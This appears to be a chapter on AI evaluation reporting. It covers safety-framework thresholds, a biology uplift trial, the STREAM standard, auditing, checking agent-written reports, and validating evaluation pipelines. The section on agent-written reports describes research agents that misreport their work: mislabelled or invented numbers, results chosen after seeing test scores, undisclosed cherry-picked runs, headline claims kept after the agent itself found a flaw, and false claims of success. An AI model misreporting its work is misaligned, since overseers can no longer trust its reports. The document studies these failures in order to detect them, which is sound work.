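A threshold is useful only if some result could cross it. Many developers describe their thresholds in a *safety framework*, a policy on how the company will identify and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

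Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because of the choice of standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its rules. But a company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%, so a large part of the gap isn't due to the difficulty of the problem. The grades measure written commitments, and a company may act more or less carefully than its policy requires.

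Suppose model A's developer had promised to add safeguards if the model gave "significant" help to novices. After seeing a result of 52.5%, the developer could decide that help becomes significant at 60%, and after seeing 65%, it could decide on 70%. It would never have to break its promise, and a reader couldn't tell that the threshold had changed.

### One biology trial and its different endpoints

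The choice of *endpoint*, the outcome by which a study judges success, can change the message as much as the choice of threshold. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether language models help novices with laboratory work, instead of inferring it from benchmark scores. In this trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

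The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered the main endpoint as completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in research.

| Endpoint | With models | Internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main endpoint) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
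| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | P = 0.025 |
| A "typical" task, estimated afterwards | – | – | ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. One could truthfully report from this table that models made no significant difference, that they significantly improved cell culture among people who attended regularly, or that they raised success on a typical task by about 40%.

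The main result is good evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't enable most novices to complete the workflow in eight weeks. But only nine people finished in total, so it is poor evidence that the models gave no help. With five successes in the internet group, the group with model access would have needed about 13 for a significant difference at the usual 5% level. If the models had truly doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have detected the effect less than half the time.

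The cell-culture result shows how the denominator affects significance. The P value fell from 0.059 to 0.025 when the analysis left out 25 people who had dropped out or attended fewer than 35 sessions. Only four of the 25 had succeeded, two in each group. The cell-culture result was also one of several comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would be significant by chance.

The ratio of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after the trial. The model allows for differences between people and pools all five tasks, which gives it more data than the main endpoint. It put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%, so modest help is more likely than not. But the 95% interval includes the possibility of no benefit, and choosing an analysis after the results are in makes a chance finding more likely. Hong and colleagues labelled the analysis post hoc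 and checked that other models gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

The statistical model estimated that novices with an AI model were 1.32 times as likely to complete the full three-task sequence as novices without one. Cubing the 1.42 would give 2.9, which is wrong because the same people tend to succeed at several tasks and the AI models helped more with some tasks than others. They gave usable instructions for cell culture but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembling DNA.

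The intervals for the main endpoint and the typical task both have an upper limit of 2.62. The later analysis therefore makes it less likely that the models hindered people, but it doesn't change the upper limit on how much they may have helped. Without a model, 6.6% of people finished, so a ratio of 2.62 would mean that about 17% finished with one. Judging whether that is acceptable requires a threshold, which the trial can't provide. The trial also can't show that a model released in 2026 is safe, because it tested models available a year earlier.

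### An index rated by the company's own models

Some claims about risk rest on an index instead of a test with known answers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work. The 26% figure therefore depends on what counts as leading and on whether a model can judge this correctly.

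Suppose the rater recognises 90% of the work that Claude leads, but wrongly counts 10% of the rest as led by Claude. A measured share of 26% would then mean a true share of 20%. Errors that large seem unlikely if Anthropic used the same method throughout, because they would have produced a figure of at least 10% in February. But the errors could have grown since then, as more work moved close to the line between leading and assisting. Human ratings of a random sample would show how much they have grown. We can't infer the direction of any bias from Anthropic's incentives, because a high figure may attract investors but also worry regulators.

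### What STREAM asks a report to state

STREAM breaks these questions down into 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Examples of what the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat | the danger that the test concerns, a sample question, and scores that would rule the danger in or out |
| Test and scoring | number of questions, answer format, checks on the answer key and graders |
| Elicitation | exact model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits |
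| Performance | average or highest score, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Comparison | who the human participants were, how they scored and what motivated them |
| Interpretation | the conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and how long staff had to consider the results |

A report gets one point for meeting a criterion in full and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. One criterion concerns thresholds, and this invented item would fail it:

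> "Model A scored 52% on our laboratory test. This does not indicate a concerning level of capability."

This version would meet it:

> "Before testing, we told a government institute that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks this skill. Higher scores would lead to further tests. Model A scored 52% (95% interval 45% to 59%)."

The score is the same in both, but only the second item gives a result that would have changed the developer's mind.

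Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. Google was the only company to give confidence intervals for the virology test and the only one to omit human scores. None of the reports included a sample question, fully described elicitation or specified a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusion.

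All three scorers had helped write STREAM, so this wasn't an independent test of whether STREAM has the right criteria. As precautions, two of them graded most tests separately, and they invited each company to object before settling the results. The reports came out before STREAM, so the low scores don't show that anyone broke a rule. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, and other developers' reports from that period were probably worse.

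McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to grade only the reporting of tests, so a high score wouldn't mean that a model is safe. A developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test. That limitation is acceptable because a full description lets an expert recognise that the test is useless.

### Reasons for withholding details

Developers have legitimate reasons to leave things out. Publishing a question could help an attacker or let future models train on it, as with model A's harmful requests. Human experts are expensive, and export rules sometimes restrict who may take part.

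These reasons justify leaving out much less than the reports did. The Opus 4 report described a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. Publishing one question would expose 3% of the set, and the company could black out hazardous details such as the name of a virus. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (March 2025) recommended this. The forum is an industry body whose founders include all three companies, yet none of the companies' reports that spring contained an example.

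If the method itself is dangerous to publish, such as a way around the safeguards, STREAM lets the developer show the details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust the outside body, but this is still better than relying on the developer's word alone. Neither danger nor leakage is a reason to omit the number of questions, the confidence interval or the number of runs. Effort isn't much of a reason either, since a developer that has run the test already has this information. McCaslin and colleagues found that many criteria take only a few sentences to meet.

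Reports on freely downloadable models can be even less specific. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Although 75.2% had safety-specific fields, many gave only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without describing a test procedure or an observed failure.

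### A survey of 101,955 published results

The EvalEval Coalition's Evaluation Cards project has produced the most extensive survey of such gaps. In June 2026 its collection held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. The project's software gathers results from public leaderboards, evaluation tools and contributors, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and checks which settings are present.

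The project then groups the results into 50,461 entries, each for one model, one benchmark and one way of scoring. An entry has a gap if it is missing the temperature or the maximum output length or, for tests of agents, the harness, the evaluation plan or the limits. 96.5% of entries had a gap. For 98.2% of the model–benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers could rarely check a score against another source.

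In 94 of 181 groups of comparable results reported by different organisations (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For GPT-5 on the maths test MATH-500, three organisations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

These figures need several qualifications:

- The collection isn't a random sample. It contains what the software found and people contributed, with too many English-language benchmarks and leading models.
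- The 181 groups are a tiny part of it. Counted over all pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% showed a difference above the limit.
- The 5% rule ignores sampling noise, so small tests will sometimes exceed it by chance.
- Matching names can create false disagreements. Two organisations reported 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on the same benchmark, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, and they may not have tested the same one.

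A missing field may also mean that the software didn't capture a setting that the developer had published elsewhere. On 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider reported, developers' entries had 0.0% of the basic settings and outsiders' had 16.6%. Developers probably do document less, but some of the gap could arise because outsiders more often use tools that record settings automatically.

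The same problem affects the finding that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the 28 fields the project checks for. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the collection. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore mostly reflects that two-thirds of the benchmarks had no description in the collection, which doesn't mean they were poorly documented.

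The figures also change with the collection. An undated copy of the project's website, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, covers 134,652 entries and reports that 78% have an undisclosed setting. Either figure supports the claim that most scores are published without basic settings, but a report that quotes 96.5% should give that figure's date and definition.

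### What outside assessors can see and publish

Readers can't check most of these claims themselves, so many depend on outside assessors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most assessors still worked from public information and publicly available products. Developers who gave assessors more access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public. Those developers could influence what the assessors examined, when they examined it and what they published.

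An assessor in this position can repeat a test but may not be able to tell whether the company ran it five times and reported only one result. Even METR's overall conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on OpenAI's own scores.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best practice in January 2026. The next uses more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company more broadly. Only the highest would rule out serious deception by the company, and the two highest weren't yet feasible. They suggest giving a full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and a shorter or redacted one to everyone else.

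Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess models or promote audits, so they have an interest in more auditing. Their diagnosis is still persuasive because it matches what published reports leave out. They also recognise that paying auditors creates a conflict of interest, and call for disclosing financial ties and experimenting with payment that doesn't depend on the company being audited.

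The law gives outsiders some help. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice under the AI Act must give the EU's AI Office frameworks that meet certain criteria. It is still unclear what counts as a violation in California. Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

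In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. These evaluators could see abandoned runs, changes to thresholds and disagreements among staff, none of which appear in a system card. How much this helps the public depends on the terms, especially who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them and whether they can publish without the company's approval. If they need approval, they may still persuade the company to correct a misleading claim before release, but readers won't learn about the claims it refused to correct.

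## Checking reports written by AI agents

An evaluator can now have an AI agent run the test, compute the scores and write the report. If the company does this for model A, the same agent produces both the 95.1% score and the evidence for it. A reviewer who compares the report with the agent's own summary of the runs learns only whether the agent's two accounts agree. To check the score independently, the reviewer needs records that the agent doesn't write, such as the harness's log of every request and reply.

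Outsiders often can't get the records they need to check an AI agent's report. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

Most of the evidence about agents' reports comes from research papers rather than safety evaluations. In both, the agent runs something, scores it, fills in a table and makes a claim.

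### Numbers attached to the wrong result

*Into the Unknown*, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, gave nine agents 15 open research problems each, in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. The agents ran experiments and wrote a paper on each problem. An LLM judge then checked the 135 papers for research integrity and passed only 21. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined the judge's reasons and the agents' files to find out what had gone wrong.

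The most common failure was a mismatch between the paper and the work it described. Checks that the code did what the paper described failed 52% of the time, and checks that numbers could be traced to recorded outputs failed 38% of the time. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Checks for cheating, such as writing a result directly into the code, failed about 1% of the time.

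The pass rate depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model grade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, 158 matched a recorded result for the quantity described, and the other 53 were unsupported. Six of the unsupported numbers appeared nowhere in the agent's files, while 47 appeared there with a different meaning. For example, one paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the files recorded that score for the baseline. Another paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values with the wrong label.

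That estimate is probably less reliable than it looks, because an invented number would usually match something too. To test this, the researchers changed each number slightly, turning 0.4583 into 0.4590, for example. About 87% of the altered numbers still matched some entry in the files, or 72% when the researchers ignored bulk data. So if agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, around 40 to 46 might have matched by chance, close to the 47 that did. The better evidence for mislabelling is that most of the matches were for closely related quantities, with only a few from unrelated lines such as timers. Mislabelling clearly happens, but how common it is compared with invention remains uncertain.

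### Tracing a number to its source

Whatever the true share, searching the files for a reported number is a poor check, since nearly any number will turn up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares labels:

1. It extracts each number from the paper, together with the words around it or the headings of its row and column.
2. It finds every entry in the machine-written result files that rounds to that number.
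3. It scores how well each entry's label and file path match the words in the paper.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly wrong numbers, and certifies the original only if its best score reaches 0.12 and beats all ten.

With $C$ for the set of words around the number and $E$ for the words attached to the entry, the score is

$$s=\frac{|C\cap E|}{\sqrt{|C\cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

If six words come from the paper, five come from the entry and three appear in both, the score is $3/\sqrt{8\times 6}$, or 0.43. In one real case, a paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program didn't certify the number. The human annotators had also labelled the number as coming from the wrong source.

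The annotators agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certifications (92%). But the program certified only about a third of the numbers that people could trace, and most of the numbers it left uncertified were fine. A missing certificate is therefore a reason for a person to check the number, not proof of an error.

An LLM given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 mislabelled ones. On claims the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable.

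Checking only a report's headline numbers can miss problems with the others. The judge gave papers by Claude Opus 5.5 high marks for integrity after looking at two or three aspects of number traceability per paper. The program could certify only 14% of the numbers in those papers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra, though the Astra figure comes from only four papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus reports its main results correctly and other numbers less reliably, but they haven't labelled enough of its numbers to be sure.

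### Choosing results after seeing the test scores

A correctly labelled number can still mislead if the agent picked it from many. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested for this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, using two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both systems run several experiments and score them internally to decide which one to write up. The scoring should use validation data, which researchers set aside for making choices, and leave the test data for a final measurement.

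The researchers took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the best experiment on validation data became the worst on test data. A sound selection step would have made the same choices as before. Instead, both systems favoured experiments with high test scores, even when their training and validation scores were weak.

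This flaw is in the systems' design, because their developers gave the selection step access to test results. Developers can easily fix it by withholding those results until the choice is final. The systems are also old, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a 2026 model would choose on its own.

A newer case study suggests current agents can make the same mistake without a built-in selection step. In InnovationEval, by Owen (2026) at Epoch AI, agents carried out AI research projects. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents launched many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen removed the selection that was outside the task's scope, so much of the gain was apparently luck.

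Luo and colleagues found another omission that would be hard to see in a finished paper. They flipped 30% of the labels in a dataset, so even a perfect method should score about 70%. Agent Laboratory reported 71.0% in one run, but the code showed that it had tested on only part of the data. In another run, it made up a dataset to speed up the work. Neither paper mentioned the change.

They then measured how much the records help a reviewer. An LLM auditor that saw only the final paper classified papers as flawed or sound with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%, though it still misclassified about a quarter of the papers.

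### Flaws noticed and left in the report

An agent may also find the problem itself and publish anyway. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight combinations of model and harness 100 research tasks each, drawn mainly from published science. The agents planned the work, searched the literature, ran experiments, wrote a report and reviewed it. An AI judge then checked the complete record of all 800 runs for 45 patterns of failure.

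In 660 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work but left the conclusion unchanged, which was the most common pattern. In one run, the task was to test whether a simple model could forecast the energy demand of heating and cooling systems better than a neural network. The agent reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical. The agent wrote in the review section that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

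Retraining the network, or comparing the simple model with a basic forecast, would have fixed this. The agent had already suggested the comparison in its review. The warning was in the report but not in the abstract, so a manager who read only the abstract would have missed it.

The 82.5% is a rough figure. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, about 85% of the failures the judge reported were correct, and it found about 81% of the failures the experts had identified. Fei and colleagues give no separate accuracy for this pattern, and they have less confidence in the group of patterns that includes it. The judge also reported about 16 of the 45 patterns per run on average, which suggests that its threshold for a failure was low. Every agent also had to review its own report, and an agent told to look for flaws will usually write some down. The pattern seems to be common, but the figure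 doesn't show that four in five agent-written reports are worthless.

In other cases the agent doesn't detect the failure. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with a chain of AI agents. Three of the attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The agents repeatedly reported success despite clear failures, and drafts described the work as the first of its kind regardless of the results.

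Trehan and Chopra traced the false claims of success to the way information passed between agents. One agent ran the experiments and wrote a summary, and the next agent judged the results from that summary instead of the raw logs, so optimism in the summary carried over into the judgment. Even in the fourth attempt, which led to an accepted conference paper, the agents missed meaningless output until a person stepped in. The study shows how these errors arise, but the researchers didn't count how often they happened.

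### Two case studies without hidden results

The best evidence on the other side comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

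The papers were poor, but the researchers reviewed the raw model calls and all the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to make a conclusion more compelling. The agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up for negative findings. In one project, the agent tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the agent's headline claim. In the other, a new result seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Both agents also supplied code for reproducing their results.

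The main agents delegated work to subagents, which invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agents had been instructed to double-check the subagents' work, and they caught each error before the final draft. The researchers then repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness. The model registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one.

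This surprised the team. Seven of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick or to search the data for a significant result.

A negative finding can also be overstated. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. A reviewer called this "a huge leap". Some of the collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result was close to gaming the task. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed because they counted a paper as gaming only if it deceived its reviewer into giving it a high score. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't simply report that they had made no progress, which may have pushed them towards a negative claim.

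### Why the studies disagree

The choice of model can't explain the difference, because Opus 4.8 was also tested in two of the less favourable studies. None of its 15 papers in *Into the Unknown* passed the integrity check. In the study by Fei and colleagues, it had the fewest failures of the eight systems, but still about 14 per run. Models do differ, however, since 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers in *Into the Unknown* passed the check, while six of the nine agents had none that passed.

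Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for results that an agent had hidden or distorted to improve its story. A paper that reports ten repetitions when there were nine might not count, and they don't report tracing every number to its source. Their finding on cheating fits that of Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who saw many mismatches but little sign of cheating. It fits less well with that of Fei and colleagues, who report overclaiming with concealed negative results in 78% of runs. That category combines overclaiming and concealment, however, so the share of runs with concealment could be much lower.

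The tasks probably also matter. The agents in InnovationEval had to show improvements on particular datasets, so a lucky run helped them. The agents in the two case studies were writing for expert reviewers, and AI reviewers criticized their drafts over many rounds and usually rejected them. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. In the 800 shorter runs, each agent reviewed its own report, and nothing forced it to act on what it found. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the incentive or only the reviewer.

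Two case studies without concealment also can't show that concealment is rare. If every project had the same chance of a hidden result, finding none in two projects would be compatible with a rate as high as 78%. The case studies do show that agents can report failure honestly over several days of work, even though they had been asked to produce a publishable paper.

### Pressure from the person who wants the result

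An agent's report can be misleading because of what the person using it asked for. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyse A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different groups of users and compare the results. Some employees asked the agent whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect, or whether there was a valid reason to remove a date that prevented a significant result. In "a number of sessions" the agent complied and recommended steps such as dropping unfavourable days. The paper doesn't say how many sessions, and it covers only this agent.

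Even if a change to a product has no effect, an employee who checks four separate weeks at the usual 5% level has about a 19% chance of finding at least one that looks significant. Checking every overlapping seven-day period raises that chance further. This search would once have taken an analyst hours, but an agent does it in seconds.

Meta's agent chooses which analyses to run, and ordinary code computes every reported quantity. This protects against invented numbers but not against a biased choice of dates, because the code correctly computes the result for whichever week the user prefers. Daley and colleagues therefore also audit completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions made after seeing results, and experiments extended after someone looked at the data. They allow open-ended searching for debugging, but want product launch decisions to rest on metrics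 and a duration fixed in advance.

An evaluation team could face the same pressure before a release. If a manager asks the agent for "a fair subset" on which model A refuses at least 97% of harmful requests, the agent may find one. Reviewers should therefore see the instructions people gave the agent as well as its output.

### Checks for an agent-written report

Reviewers should first trace every number in the report, including those in the text and minor tables, to an entry in the harness's raw logs, because a summary written by the agent can repeat the agent's mistakes. The entry must match the reported model version, prompt, test set and statistic as well as the value. A program can confirm the easy cases, an LLM can help sort the rest, and a person should examine any that remain unresolved.

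Checking is much easier when code fills in the tables. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think that inserting values directly from result files, instead of letting the agent retype them, would remove most of the mislabelling they saw. They haven't tested this, and an agent could still insert the wrong entry. Taking the label from the same record as the number would reduce that risk. For example, if a log entry contains "model B, severe requests, 95 of 100", all of it should appear in the table.

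Meta's reporting tool won't produce a report if a required section is empty or if any table or figure lacks a link to the analysis that produced it. Daley and colleagues found that this made repeated reports more consistent, but they don't say whether it made them more accurate. When the agent answered questions on a forum without such a template, its answers were correct less often, but those questions may also have been harder.

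Reviewers also need to see every trial. Suppose an agent tested model A under three sets of instructions, and the harness logged these runs:

| Run | Instructions | Requests refused | In the agent's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | version 1 | 902 of 1,000 | not mentioned |
| 15 | version 2 | 951 of 1,000 | headline number |
| 16 | version 2, repeated | 939 of 1,000 | not mentioned |
| 17 | version 3 | stopped after 412 requests | not mentioned |

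The 95.1% in the draft matches run 15 exactly. Only the full list of runs shows that the same set-up scored 93.9% when the agent repeated it, that other instructions gave 90.2%, and that run 17 stopped, which someone needs to investigate. The harness should create this list automatically, because an agent that leaves a run out of its report may also leave it out of its notes.

Finally, the pipeline should block a report if the agent wrote in its own notes that the result was invalid. Fei and colleagues propose blocking it until either the result or the claim is changed, though they haven't tested the idea. In the energy example, the agent would have had to retrain the neural network or remove the 22.4% from the abstract, not just add a caveat further down.

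Searching for words such as "broken" or "uninterpretable" would find some of the notes in which an agent criticises its own work, but it would also flag harmless notes, so a person or a second model should read each match in context. Every serious flaw then needs a recorded outcome: the agent fixed it, the claim was changed, or a named person decided that it didn't affect the result. A separate reviewer should also look for flaws, because an agent has a reason to criticise its work less if that criticism can block its report.

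## Validating an evaluation pipeline before publication

An evaluation *pipeline* is everything between the test cases and the published report: the harness, the scorer, the stored records, the code that computes the scores, and the person or AI agent who writes the text. A fault in any of these can change the headline number without causing an error message. The eight steps below are for finding different faults. They start with the plan and the records because the later steps depend on both.

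| Step | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the analysis plan | metrics and exclusions chosen to suit the result | a bad plan, or secret trials before it |
| 2. Lock the case-level records | later edits and deletions | records that were wrong from the start |
| 3. Reconcile the counts | lost, duplicated or relabelled cases | wrong scores on cases that are present |
| 4. Recompute the headline number | mistakes in the calculation | mistakes in the scores |
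| 5. Insert known failures | a scorer or report that hides failures | failures nobody thought of inserting |
| 6. Re-run an old model | unnoticed changes in the test | faults that affect both reports |
| 7. Read transcripts | misread replies and broken tasks | rare problems outside the sample |
| 8. Get an outsider to reproduce the result | undocumented settings and manual fixes | flaws in the shared test cases or scorer |

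### Writing the plan and locking the records

For model A, the plan lists the 1,000 requests with their categories, the instructions, the judge, the rules for crashes and unreadable replies, the number of runs, the headline number and any minimum the model must reach. NAAIMES describes preregistration as approving the experiments and draft reports before evaluators start setting up the model. Drafting the report early, with blanks for the numbers, makes the staff choose the headline number before they know which one looks best.

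They still need to try out prompts, and they should use other requests for that. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using two to five cases to look at the model's behaviour by hand, 70% to 80% of the cases for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the reported score. Following this split exactly would leave about 250 requests for model A's reported score and roughly double its margin of error. NAAIMES notes that a large test doesn't need such a large share for tuning, so the company could write 100 extra requests for practice and keep the full 1,000 for the reported score.

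*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), a study of three leading models, locked its whole specification in a version-control system before collecting any data. If the researchers find a flaw later, they leave the original file unchanged. Their software also compares the model identifier returned with each reply against the one in the plan, and stops if they differ. This check won't detect an update if the provider keeps the same model name, so *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also asks for the access date and, for open-weight models, the exact checkpoint.

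A dated analysis plan proves less in AI testing than in a clinical trial, because anyone can run a released model in private and write the plan afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to the analysis and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find, using language models to detect AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020 and to classify whether people had eaten fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days. They counted a set-up as manipulated if it moved the result at least 3 points past the true value. The manipulation failed to carry over to the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. In a preregistered test, it failed to carry over in 6 of 7 cases.

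These figures warrant caution because the food task had only 100 pairs of days. A model that answered at random would pass the 3-point threshold about 31% of the time, so about 69% of lucky results would disappear on such a model anyway. The protocol is still useful because it blocks both lucky and manipulated results. A company testing a particular model can't wait for the next one, but it can lock the plan before it trains the version it will release.

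The records need a lock too. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the fingerprint. The harness can chain the fingerprints, so that each one depends on the record $r_i$ and on all the records before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, r_i)$$

If the company gives the last fingerprint to an outsider on the day of the test, it can't alter record 17 later without causing a mismatch. The fingerprint doesn't reveal any of the harmful requests. It also doesn't show whether any runs are missing from the file, so the harness should number each run before it starts. If somebody then drops a run, there will be a gap in the numbering.

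In Every Eval Ever, the shared repository built by Batzner and colleagues, accepted records never change, and contributors add corrections and retractions as separate entries.

### Checking the fields and the counts

Analysis code usually finds data by field name. If an update renames the field `refused` to `refusal`, a program that doesn't check for missing fields may record a zero for every case. Summary scores can also be wrong if the unit changes from 0–1 to 0–100, or if the direction (whether higher or lower is better) changes. Batzner and colleagues point out that a score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity measure but poor on a coding test. Their format therefore stores the direction and range with each score. It also records an unknown setting as unknown instead of filling in a default.

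The following check stops the pipeline when any of this goes wrong.

```
# Step 3a: check the fields
FIELDS = {"case_id", "category", "status", "reply", "refused"}
METRIC = {"unit": "0 or 1", "better": "higher"}

if records.metric != METRIC: stop("unit or score direction changed")
for r in records:
    if fields(r) != FIELDS: stop("field renamed, added or lost")
    if r.status == "scored":
        if r.refused not in {0, 1}: stop("score missing or out of range")
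        if r.reply is empty: stop("empty reply has a score")
    else if r.refused is not missing:
        stop("missing value became a zero or a pass")
```

The rule about empty replies comes from real cases. When Batzner and colleagues re-ran parts of HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, they found that the official records for one model on one test contained only empty replies, each scored zero. Their run produced non-empty replies and low but non-zero scores.

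A scorer can also count an empty reply as a pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried an agent that returned nothing on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It passed 38% of them, while an agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35%. The empty replies passed because some tasks were deliberately impossible and the scorer counted doing nothing as correct.

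Next, the number of planned cases has to equal the number with a score, plus the number without one (because the run crashed, timed out or gave an unreadable result), plus the number excluded under the plan.

```
# Step 3b: reconcile the cases with the plan
found = sort((r.case_id, r.category) for r in records)
if found != sort(plan.cases): stop("case lost, duplicated or relabelled")

for c in plan.categories:
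    n = count records in c by status
    if n.scored + n.no_score + n.excluded != plan.size[c]:
        stop("counts do not add up")
    print(c, plan.size[c], n.scored, n.no_score, n.excluded)
```

Comparing the names of the saved requests with those in the plan catches errors that the totals miss. If the software loses one request and saves another twice, the total is still 1,000. Comparing categories as well shows whether anyone has moved a request from "severe" to "ordinary" since the plan was written.

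Evaluation pipelines often lose cases during filtering. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the UK and US government AI institutes, METR and others, recommends removing incomplete runs and checking that each model has the same number of samples on each test. After filtering, its example database holds 1,247 transcripts from four models and 15 security challenges. If every model had attempted every challenge equally often, the total would be a multiple of 60, which 1,247 is not. Either the design was uneven or the filter removed some runs, and readers can tell which only if they know how many runs were planned.

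### Recomputing the headline number

A second person should compute the headline number from the locked records, writing new code from the plan instead of reusing the main code, because any bug in a shared function would be in both programs.

```
# Step 4: recompute the score
counted = [r for r in records if r.status == "scored"]
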